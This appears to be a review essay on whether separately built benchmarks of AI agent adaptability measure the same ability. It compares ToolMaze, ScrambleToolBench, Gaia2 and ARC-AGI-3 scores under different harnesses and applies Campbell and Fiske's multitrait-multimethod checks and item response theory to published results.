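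The nine models averaged 60.7% with working tools and 23.0% across the four faults. Transient error codes lowered the average only to 51.8%, while the other three faults lowered it to 13.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the faulty tasks with a prompt warning that tools may fail and telling the agent to check whether the data make sense, which raised the average to 32.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (from Google) improved most on the tasks where a permanent error code left no other route, handling 9% correctly without the warning and 60% with it. So the low score came at least partly from agents having no indication that they could stop, rather than from an inability to adapt.

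### Relearning tools whose names move

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names of 28 commands with labels such as fn_3d8a and disguises their inputs and outputs, so the agent has to learn what each command does by trying it. The agent then faces five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each.

Three further difficulties can be added once the names are scrambled. In the drift condition, seven of the 28 labels change places before each new task, so a label that used to read files might now test a network connection. In the failure condition, 15% of valid commands return a timeout. In the window condition, the agent has to finish some tasks within ten actions of a trigger, and it sees a countdown.

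The table shows how often the 15 models completed all five tasks, averaged across models. Each model played 20 episodes per condition.

| Condition | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Real tool names | 93% |
| Scrambled names, no further difficulty | 32% |
| Scrambled names with drift | 23% |
| Scrambled names with timeouts | 26% |
| Scrambled names with time limits | 19% |
| All three difficulties together | 3% |

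Most of the drop comes from scrambling the names in the first place. A few models handled drift almost perfectly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed every drift episode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90%.

Toh and colleagues argue that even these models did not adapt well, because there is an easy way to recover. Suppose the agent calls the label that used to read files and gets a response from the network tool. If it kept notes, it knows the network tool's old label and can call that next. Each response points to another label in the same way, and the chain reaches the file reader after at most six extra calls. A task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is

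1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4) = 0.71

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. Multiplying by six gives an expected cost of 4.25 extra actions per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took 23.7 actions per task beyond the minimum, and Claude Sonnet 5 took 31.9. Both models also wasted actions when the labels stayed put, so drift alone added about 19 and 21 actions, between four and five times the expected number. That comparison is a little harsh, because the expected number assumes that the agent has already identified all 28 tools, and neither model had. After discovering a moved label, Gemini called the next one in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. The high success rates clearly came from searching within a generous limit. Whether that counts as adaptability depends on whether the claim is about reaching the goal or about reasoning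 from the change.

### Partial information and changes the agent expects

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests LLM agents with a text game on a grid. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, the game misreports some of those squares, and certain tiles follow rules the agent has to discover. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to a fixed square every 50, and the agent's actions become less reliable after 100.

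The prompt warns the agent that the world may change and that observations may be wrong. A log records some of the changes. The agent succeeds if it gets out within the step limit. The table gives success rates over 50 games for each grid size.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
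| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Chance could explain much of the instability in the ranking, though Pezeshkpour and Hruschka may be right that it shows different strategies suit different kinds of uncertainty. With 50 games, a success rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the top four models on the largest grid are only 12 points apart. Without Qwen3-235B, which fails everywhere, the rank correlation between the two larger grids is exactly zero. If a test's ranking doesn't hold on a slightly bigger grid, it is unlikely to match the rankings from other tests.

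They also switched the difficulties on one at a time. Being moved every ten steps helped GPT-5.2, which won nearly every game, perhaps because it saw new places without having to travel to them. Each result comes from only five games, but this one suggests that a change in the environment does not always make a task harder.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and shopping. It has 800 scenarios written by people, and one of its five main categories is called Adaptability. In one example, the user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend and to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. The friend then replies, and the agent receives a notification.

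So the agent knows in advance what might change and what to do about it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which uses Gaia2 to test a different system, describes this category as adjusting to updates or events that change the requirements or relevant information. Such tasks require the agent to revise a plan, but they require little of the noticing that AGNI was designed to test.

An automatic checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. Froger and colleagues tested ten models in 14 configurations, because some models ran with several levels of reasoning. They used the same harness throughout and ran each scenario three times. Adaptability scores ranged from 1.9% for Llama 3.3 70B to 42.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

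### Why good tests could disagree

| Test | What changes | Warning to the agent | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze | A tool returns errors or false data, once or permanently | None, or a general one in the second version | Retrying, finding another route, or stopping when there is none |
| ScrambleToolBench | Tool labels move, commands time out, time runs short | Countdown for the time limit only | Finishing the tasks |
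| Grid game | Rules, hazards, position and the agent's own reliability | General warning and a log | Leaving with three key fragments |
| Gaia2 Adaptability | New messages or events arrive | The instruction may describe the possible change | Carrying out exactly the required actions |

These tests cover at least three abilities, and an agent could easily be good at one and bad at another. An agent recovers from a passing fault by keeping its original belief and trying again, but it learns a lasting change by giving that belief up. An agent acting on partial information has to decide how much to find out first, even when nothing has changed.

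A habit that raises one adaptability score could lower another. Retrying makes sense when a fault will pass, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode in that condition of ScrambleToolBench, immediately repeating the command after 71.8% of timeouts. With all three difficulties combined, it did so after 83.5% of timeouts, called outdated labels 5.3 times per task (compared with 2.3 under drift alone) and completed no episodes. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated commands after only 19.0% of timeouts in the combined condition, called outdated labels 1.3 times per task and completed 25% of its episodes, the best result of any model without added memory. These results come from only two models, so they can't establish a general trade-off.

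Stopping early causes a similar conflict. Every time GPT-5.4 failed a scrambled episode, it had ended the episode itself. ScrambleToolBench counts that as failure because the task was always solvable. In ToolMaze, stopping is the correct response to a permanent fault when no other route exists. If the two scores conflicted, a developer would first need to decide which behaviour the deployed agent should have.

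### Too few models in common

The direct check is to compare how the tests rank the same models. Only seven models appear in more than one of the five tests, including AGNI. Each table cell gives the score under changed conditions, and a dash means the team did not test the model.

| Model | AGNI (ET-eval) | ScrambleToolBench (drift) | ToolMaze (no warning) | Grid game | Gaia2 Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
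| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.4% | 0.05 of 5 | – | – | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.9% | 0.00 of 5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5% | – | 31.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 3.15 of 5 | 16.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 4.90 of 5 | 26.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 1.50 of 5 | – | – | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | – | 0.7% | 8.1% |

The ScrambleToolBench column shows the average number of tasks solved per episode, and the grid game column averages results across the three grid sizes. Even these settings are not fully comparable, because each team used its own harness and reasoning levels.

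Of the 35 cells, 20 are empty, and none of the ten possible pairs of tests has more than two models in common. With two models, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so it carries almost no information. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Qwen3.6-27B on both ToolMaze and ScrambleToolBench, but a stronger model would probably beat a weaker one on any two tests. GPT-5.4-mini does much better than GPT-OSS-120B on AGNI, but both score so close to zero on ScrambleToolBench that their order there is meaningless. The published scores therefore cannot show whether separately built adaptability tests agree, and nobody has checked whether these five do.

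The tests are also less separate than their authorship suggests, because GPT-5.5 helped to write both ToolMaze and AGNI. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the ToolMaze tasks, and these two models took the top two places under faults when the prompt included the warning. If the two tests turned out to agree, GPT-5.5's role in writing both could be part of the reason.

### When changed conditions reorder the models

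Each team's own scores allow a narrower check of whether models keep the same order when conditions change. The published results give these rank correlations.

| Test | Ordinary condition | Changed condition | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze | Working tools | Four faults, no warning | 9 | 0.65 |
| ToolMaze | Working tools | Four faults, with warning | 9 | 0.77 |
| ScrambleToolBench | Real names | Scrambled names with drift | 15 | 0.43 |
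| ScrambleToolBench | Scrambled names | Scrambled names with drift | 15 | 0.98 |
| Gaia2 | Execution | Adaptability | 14 settings | 0.96 |

ToolMaze shows the clearest change in ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first when tools worked, at 77.0%, but fifth when they were faulty, at 21.9%. GPT-5.5 rose from fourth to first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from fifth to second. Zhu and colleagues ran the working-tool tasks twice, apparently with the same prompt, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98, so luck on those tasks is unlikely to explain the change.

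The warning in the prompt had a large effect on the rankings. The rankings under faults with and without the warning correlated at only 0.68, although the tasks, tools and faults were identical. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its score to 42.0% and rose to third. A test from another team would differ from ToolMaze in many more ways than one prompt, so a correlation of 0.68 between the two would be respectable.

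Whether drift in ScrambleToolBench seems to measure something new depends on the ordinary condition it is compared with. It does seem to when compared with performance on real tool names, but eight of the 15 models solved every task in that condition, so it could not separate them. Scrambled names without drift are a fairer starting point, and they put the models in almost the same order as drift does, so the models that were good at learning the tools were also good at relearning them. This could mean that discovery and adaptation are one ability, or that the drift score mostly measures discovery.

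In Gaia2, models' Adaptability scores follow their scores on Execution, the category for long sequences of ordinary actions, almost exactly. One exception is Kimi K2, which scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on Execution (34.2% vs. 39.2%) but above it on Adaptability (24.0% vs. 17.5%). Gaia2 also has a set called Noise, which adds random tool failures and distracting events to existing scenarios. Noise scores correlate at 0.85 with Adaptability and 0.90 with Execution, though one might expect the stronger correlation to be with Adaptability if it were a distinct trait. Froger and colleagues do not claim that the categories are separate abilities, and note that natural tasks combine several of them.

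Zhu and colleagues offer another argument that recovery is a separate ability. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points on ordinary tasks but only 4.9 points in the recovery rate. This is consistent with their argument, but it could also happen if almost every model scores near the bottom of the recovery measure, where even a large improvement in the underlying ability may barely change the score.

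### A study that would fill the table

Having every team test every model would fill the empty cells, but the results would be hard to interpret because each test has its own definition of adaptability and its own method. A better study would use one definition and vary the method. Adaptability could be defined as success after a lasting, unannounced change that the agent can overcome, which is close to AGNI's definition.

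The study would measure this trait alongside two others, ordinary task skill and factual knowledge, using three methods for each:

| | Terminal, checked by a script | Phone apps, checked action by action | Text game, won or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptability** | A folder becomes read-only | A calendar tool starts using another date format | A door starts opening in a different way |
| **Ordinary task skill** | Count errors in log files | Book a series of meetings | Collect keys and leave |
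| **Factual knowledge** | Write the answer to a question in a file | Send the answer as a message | Choose the door labelled with the answer |

Factual knowledge is a useful comparison because it should have little to do with adaptability. If scores on the adaptability tests correlate with knowledge as strongly as with one another, the tests are probably measuring general capability.

The changed tasks should not be modified versions of the ordinary ones, so that luck on one task can't affect two scores. Adaptability should be scored as success on the changed tasks, without subtracting anything, because ordinary skill already has its own row. People or fixed templates should create the changes, so that no tested model has the advantage of having written them. Every model should use the same harness and reasoning settings in all nine cells. The findings would then apply only to that harness,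 so a second study would have to vary it, as has already been done with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

Repeated runs would supply the reliabilities that the AGNI matrix lacked. With 30 models, 100 tasks per cell and five runs per task, the study would need 135,000 attempts.

Nine scores produce 36 correlations. Nine are validity values, which compare the same trait under different methods, nine compare different traits under the same method, and 18 compare scores that share neither trait nor method. Three traits are also enough to check Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement.

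### Separating trait from method

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* describes how to analyse a table like this. An older approach splits each score directly into a trait part, a method part and error. In practice, the software often fails to find a solution or returns impossible ones, such as negative variances, even on artificial data built to suit the model. Marsh and his co-authors therefore keep Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but apply them to cleaner correlations, in three steps:

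1. Measure each cell with several indicators. For agents, these could be three separate groups of tasks. A statistical model estimates what the indicators in a cell have in common, called a latent variable, and treats the rest as error.
2. Estimate the correlations between the latent variables. Random error no longer pulls them towards zero.
3. Average the validity values, subtract the average of each comparison group, and calculate a standard error for the difference. Each of Campbell and Fiske's requirements then becomes a statistical test.

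Extending the earlier model of trait and method to correlated traits shows why these comparisons can separate the two. Let t be the share of an error-free score that comes from the trait, m the share from the method, and c the correlation between two traits. If the methods are unrelated to the traits and to one another, the expected correlations are:

- same trait, different methods: t
- different traits, same method: c × t + m
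- different traits, different methods: c × t

Subtracting the third correlation from the second leaves m, the share due to the method. Suppose t is 0.6, m is 0.4 and c is 0.5. The three correlations are then 0.60, 0.70 and 0.30, and the method's share is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The validity value (0.60) is lower than the same-method correlation (0.70), so the adaptability test fails Campbell and Fiske's third requirement even though the trait accounts for more of the score than the method does. It fails because the traits are correlated, as they may well be if general capability affects both.

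Marsh and his co-authors demonstrate the approach on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, with five traits measured in each of five school subjects. Students' confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with their confidence in physics, at 0.35 with how useful they thought mathematics would be, and at 0.20 with how useful they thought physics would be. Confidence passed both comparisons, since the first correlation exceeded the other two by 0.16 and 0.31. Across all traits and subjects, the validity values, which are correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects, averaged 0.43. They exceeded the correlations between different traits in different subjects by 0.28, but those between different traits in the same subject by only 0.04.

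They also argue that the second dimension can be interesting in its own right. Mathematics is one example, and skill with a terminal is another. The same table can be used to study the methods, in which case the last comparison reverses its sign. A developer whose agents will only use a terminal might reasonably care more about terminal skill than about general adaptability.

The obstacle is again the small number of AI models. With three indicators in each of nine cells, fitting the statistical model would require estimating 27 links between indicators and latent variables, 27 error variances and 36 correlations. Estimating these 90 quantities from 30 AI models is not feasible. Testing each AI model at several reasoning levels would increase the count, but versions of one model are too alike to serve as independent cases. Until hundreds of distinct agents are available, a more realistic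 plan is to correct the ordinary correlations using the repeated runs, average them within each group, and check how much the differences change when individual AI models are left out.

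## ARC-AGI-3 under two ways of running the same model

ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, has tested several models in two harnesses. The games and the scoring rule stay the same, so the difference between a model's two scores shows fairly directly how much the harness matters.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or what counts as winning, so it has to find out by acting. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

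This is close to adaptability but not quite the same. In AGNI, the agent begins with a reasonable assumption that turns out to be false, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it begins with almost no assumptions, forms some, and has to revise them when a move has an unexpected result. Of the tests described so far, ScrambleToolBench is the most similar to ARC-AGI-3, since its agents first have to learn what each command does.

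The score compares the agent with people playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level, h, is the number of actions taken by the middle player among those who completed it (if the number is even, whichever of the two middle players used more actions). If the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

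(h / a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The run stops if the agent exceeds five times the human count. Reasoning and tool calls inside the model do not count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, and the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the game's total. No game can contribute more than 100%, so an agent that needs half as many actions as people on every level scores the same as one that only matches them.

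ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on them as official results.

### What each harness carries forward

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, the model's reasoning remains available on the next move, and the software condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

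The second harness followed a complaint. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 whole grids would fit within that limit.

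OpenAI switched on two settings in its programming interface, one that retains reasoning and one that compacts the history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces). It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

### The paired scores

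Four recent models have scores that allow a comparison. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the later figures, which ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probable) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
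| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The second figure for Claude Fable 5.2, 97.7%, is probably a Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model without naming the harness, but its scores for the other three models match their Provider Adapter scores.

The Provider Adapter helped some models more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on Standard but by 2.5 with the adapter. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points on Standard but trails it by about 2.3 with the adapter. Across the four models, the two rankings correlate at 0.40. Four models are far too few for a firm estimate, but this pattern is what method variance would produce. Two developers using the same benchmark could recommend different models because they chose different harnesses.

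Each model gained between 88% and 100% of the points still available to it, so the size of the gain mostly reflects how low the model started. We therefore can't conclude from these scores that Argon depends most on retained reasoning, even though it gained the most.

GPT-6 Astra's results also separate the effect of the harness from that of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

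| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% compare maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. At equal effort, the adapter's lead over Standard ranges from 35.9 points at maximum to 59.8 at medium. Raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24.1 points on Standard but almost nothing with the adapter. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scores 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort is set to none. Keeping earlier work apparently spares the model from redoing it. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the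 adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

Constantin also found that many reports, including one from her own outlet, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. On Standard alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Harnesses that do more than remember

Other teams have built harnesses that also organise the model's work. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) presents one called Schema. The model writes the game's rules as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan moves. This paper and OpenAI's experiment together give three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games.

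| Harness | What the model has to work with | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Recent moves and its own notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Retained reasoning and a compacted history | 38.3% |
| Schema | A program of the rules that it tests and revises | 95.4% |

The last figure is slightly inflated because, when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Even so, all three rows used the same model weights (the numbers learned in training).

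NVIDIA (2026) connected the games to AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up software for graphics chips. AVO has a lasting memory and can write and run code, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, compared with about 30% for the model alone. That baseline matches Opus 5's official score, which presumably comes from the semi-private games. If so, part of the rise is due to the public games being easier. The same problem affects The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%.

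Another weakness of public games as evidence is that anyone can study them before building a harness. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. A competition that keeps its test games hidden is a better check. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for a system built on a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which ran without internet access on one graphics card. The system had no special training on the test games. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and rereads them later. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of design and training choices, so the score can't be attributed to the harness alone.

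### What counts as the agent

ARC Prize bases its argument for a common setup on its definition of general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its human players had no preparation, and it wants models to start the same way. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding", and that testing a model with a specialised harness partly measures the intelligence of whoever designed the harness.

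The paper supports this with an early trial. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. This shows that the model could read the grid and play well, so the format was not holding it back. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness, which suggests that a harness may help in some games but not others.

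OpenAI argues that there is no neutral way to run a benchmark, because a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. Its customers can switch on both of the settings it used, so a harness that discards reasoning tests the product in a condition they can easily avoid. NVIDIA goes further and treats the model as only one component of an agent. On this view, a test should also measure the software that supplies memory, tools and feedback.

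François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, rejects harnesses built for it but accepts general settings that are open to every user of a company's interface, according to The Decoder. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue", since companies offer different settings, but thinks it is acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize has moved in the same direction. In April it planned to use one prompt and no harness for all official scores, but by September it was publishing both kinds of score.

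So the word "agent" refers to three different things. On Standard, the agent is a model and the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it is a model and its maker's memory system. In NVIDIA's test, it is a model with memory, coding tools and a supervisor. Developers should choose the version closest to the one they will deploy, and limit any claim about adaptability to that version.

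For research on adaptability as a trait, the Standard score has a specific drawback. An agent cannot revise a plan that it no longer has. If the harness discards the plan after each move, a model that writes good notes will look more adaptable than one that writes poor notes, even if both respond equally well to surprises. Fable's lead on Standard might come from better adaptation, better notes or both. If it comes from notes, Fable would probably also lead on any other adaptability test with the same kind of memory, so a convergent check needs at least two harnesses. (A shared scoring format can also make tests agree.)

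### When every score is close to 100%

The Provider Adapter reduces dependence on notes, but with it the best models' scores are too close to distinguish them well. Each of the 55 semi-private games is worth about 1.8 points, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon equals less than a game and a half. Any correlation between these scores and those from another test would depend on the results of one or two games.

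Squeezing the scores together would do no harm if every difference shrank by the same factor, because a correlation ignores the scale. The trouble is that chance differences do not shrink in step with real ones. Reliability can be written as

1 − (variance due to error / total variance)

The standard deviation of the four models' scores is about 13 points on Standard and 1.4 with the adapter. If chance adds an error with a standard deviation of one point in both cases, the reliability is 0.99 on Standard but only 0.49 with the adapter. With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.70 with a perfectly reliable second test would appear as about 0.70 using the Standard scores and 0.49 using the adapter scores. An error of about one point is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores vary between 98.4% and 99.9% with no steady trend as effort rises.

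Spearman's correction could repair that loss if the reliability were known, but it cannot help when all the scores on one test are tied. In ARC Prize's *Results*, six models score above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, and all six score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. Because their ARC-AGI-1 scores don't vary, calculating a correlation across these models would require dividing by zero.

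Action counts are the easiest remedy because ARC Prize already records them. It reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, an advantage that the capped score mostly hides. NVIDIA likewise distinguishes AVO from a rival system, VISTA, by reporting that AVO used 12% fewer actions. A tester could drop the cap and average the logarithm of h / a over all levels. Using half as many actions as the human would then raise an agent's score as much as using twice as many would lower it. Unfinished levels would need a fixed penalty. Scores would still have an upper limit, because every level takes some minimum number of actions even for an agent that knows the rules.

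Token counts are a less suitable substitute, because an agent that uses fewer tokens costs less to run but isn't necessarily more adaptable. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research in which one way of storing the history used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

Adding older or weaker models spreads the scores out, but many of these models score near the bottom of the scale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. *Results* has 19 entries with an ARC-AGI-3 score from July to November 2026. Six are above 96%, ten are at about 10% or below, and three are in between. The table below compares the entries' ranking on ARC-AGI-3 with their ranking on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that involve no interaction.

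| Models included | Number | Rank correlation, ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 0.89 |
| Above 96% on ARC-AGI-3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| About 10% or below on ARC-AGI-3 | 10 | 0.49 |

The overall figure of 0.89 depends heavily on the gap between the strong and weak groups, which almost any two tests of ability would reproduce. The list may also mix harnesses, since its 7.78% score for GPT-5.6 comes from a run without retained reasoning. The most useful additions would be models in the middle of the range, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.0%, all run in the same harness.

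A harder test would avoid both ends if it were hard for the right reason. The Standard harness already spreads the best models out, but partly by limiting their memory. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, will test whether models can come up with genuinely new ideas. That is a different ability from adaptability. A better extension for measuring adaptability would keep the current games and change one rule halfway through, after the agent has learned it. The number of extra actions the agent needs, compared with people who meet the same change, would measure how well it gives up a belief that used to be true.

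## Fifty-six benchmarks compared across fifty-three models

The comparisons of agent tests so far have involved at most 19 models and a handful of tests. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, and compared the resulting rankings pair by pair. None of the 56 measures adaptability, but developers of adaptability tests are in a similar position, with several rival tests and no trusted standard.

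### Sorting benchmarks by their stated purpose

Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires every trait to be measured by every method, and published benchmarks do not cover every combination. Desai and colleagues instead copied the phrase each benchmark's authors used to describe its purpose, and gave benchmarks with similar purposes the same label. Where possible, they took the labels from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on a common set of benchmarks.

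Of the 56 benchmarks, 17 test capability and 39 test safety. The capability benchmarks are grouped into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety benchmarks are grouped into refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful.

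Some of the labels are broad. "Unsafe behaviour" covers both hazardous knowledge about weapons and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks, so a low correlation within that group would not be surprising. "Adaptability" would be just as broad, since Singh and colleagues test it very differently from Gaia2. A tester should use narrower labels, such as the definition proposed earlier (success after a lasting, unannounced change), and fix them before looking at any correlations. Otherwise the tester can always explain away a low correlation by splitting the group afterwards.

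### Eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings

Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before comparing the rest. Four were saturated, meaning the best model beat the middle one by less than 5% of the possible score range.

The other four had a formatting problem. Three of the 53 models also had published HELM results, and on these four benchmarks the two projects ranked the three models differently. In one of the benchmarks, bAbI, the prompt calls for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions require a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instruction gets these questions wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Comparing only three models is a weak check because two unrelated rankings of three models agree one time in six, so a few bad benchmarks may have passed.

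The saturation rule is easy to apply to agent tests. Among the four models with paired ARC-AGI-3 scores, the gap between best and middle is 14.7 points in the Standard harness but only 1.2 with the Provider Adapter, so the benchmark would pass only in the Standard harness. But the rule doesn't catch tests that are too hard. With all three difficulties switched on in ScrambleToolBench, the best model completed 25% of its episodes and more than half of the models completed none. That test would pass, though it cannot rank most of the models. A tester should also check the gap between the middle and the bottom.

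### Agreement within and between groups

The remaining 48 benchmarks form 1,128 pairs. Desai and colleagues calculated each pair's rank correlation across models, then compared the average correlation for pairs with the same label to the average for pairs with different labels.

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, with an average correlation 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. But capability benchmarks with different labels agreed just as well. Excluding summarization, the difference between the same-label and different-label averages rounded to 0.00, so two reasoning tests agreed no more closely than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. These results provide convergent evidence but not discriminant evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmarks need both before anyone can use them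 to explain why a model succeeds at a task or to predict its success at related ones.

The two summarization benchmarks did separate from the others, but they are also the only ones scored with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference text. The separation could be due to the scoring rule just as easily as to summarization skill.

Among the safety benchmarks, many pairs labelled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero. Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks tended to correlate more strongly with capability scores than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but by only 0.04 on average. Ethics and privacy have only two benchmarks each, so agreement within each of these groups is a single correlation.

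Desai and colleagues suggest that the developer of a new benchmark could run it on some of their 53 models and compare the results with the models' published scores. This would be difficult for adaptability tests. Only one of the seven models tested with AGNI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is among the 53. Many of the other 52 are small or old, and would probably score close to zero on tasks in a terminal.

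### One ability or two

Rankings discard most of the data, so Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions. They used a simple form of item response theory, a family of models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. For each pair of benchmarks, they did the following:

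1. They trimmed the longer benchmark to the length of the shorter one and set aside 20% of the answers.
2. They fitted the remaining answers with one ability per model, shared by both benchmarks.
3. They fitted them again with a separate ability for each benchmark.
4. They predicted the answers they had set aside, once with each version.

The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The pair's ΔAUC is the AUC with two abilities minus the AUC with one. A value near zero means one ability predicts the answers about as well as two.

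| Pair of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same label, any capability | 0.012 |
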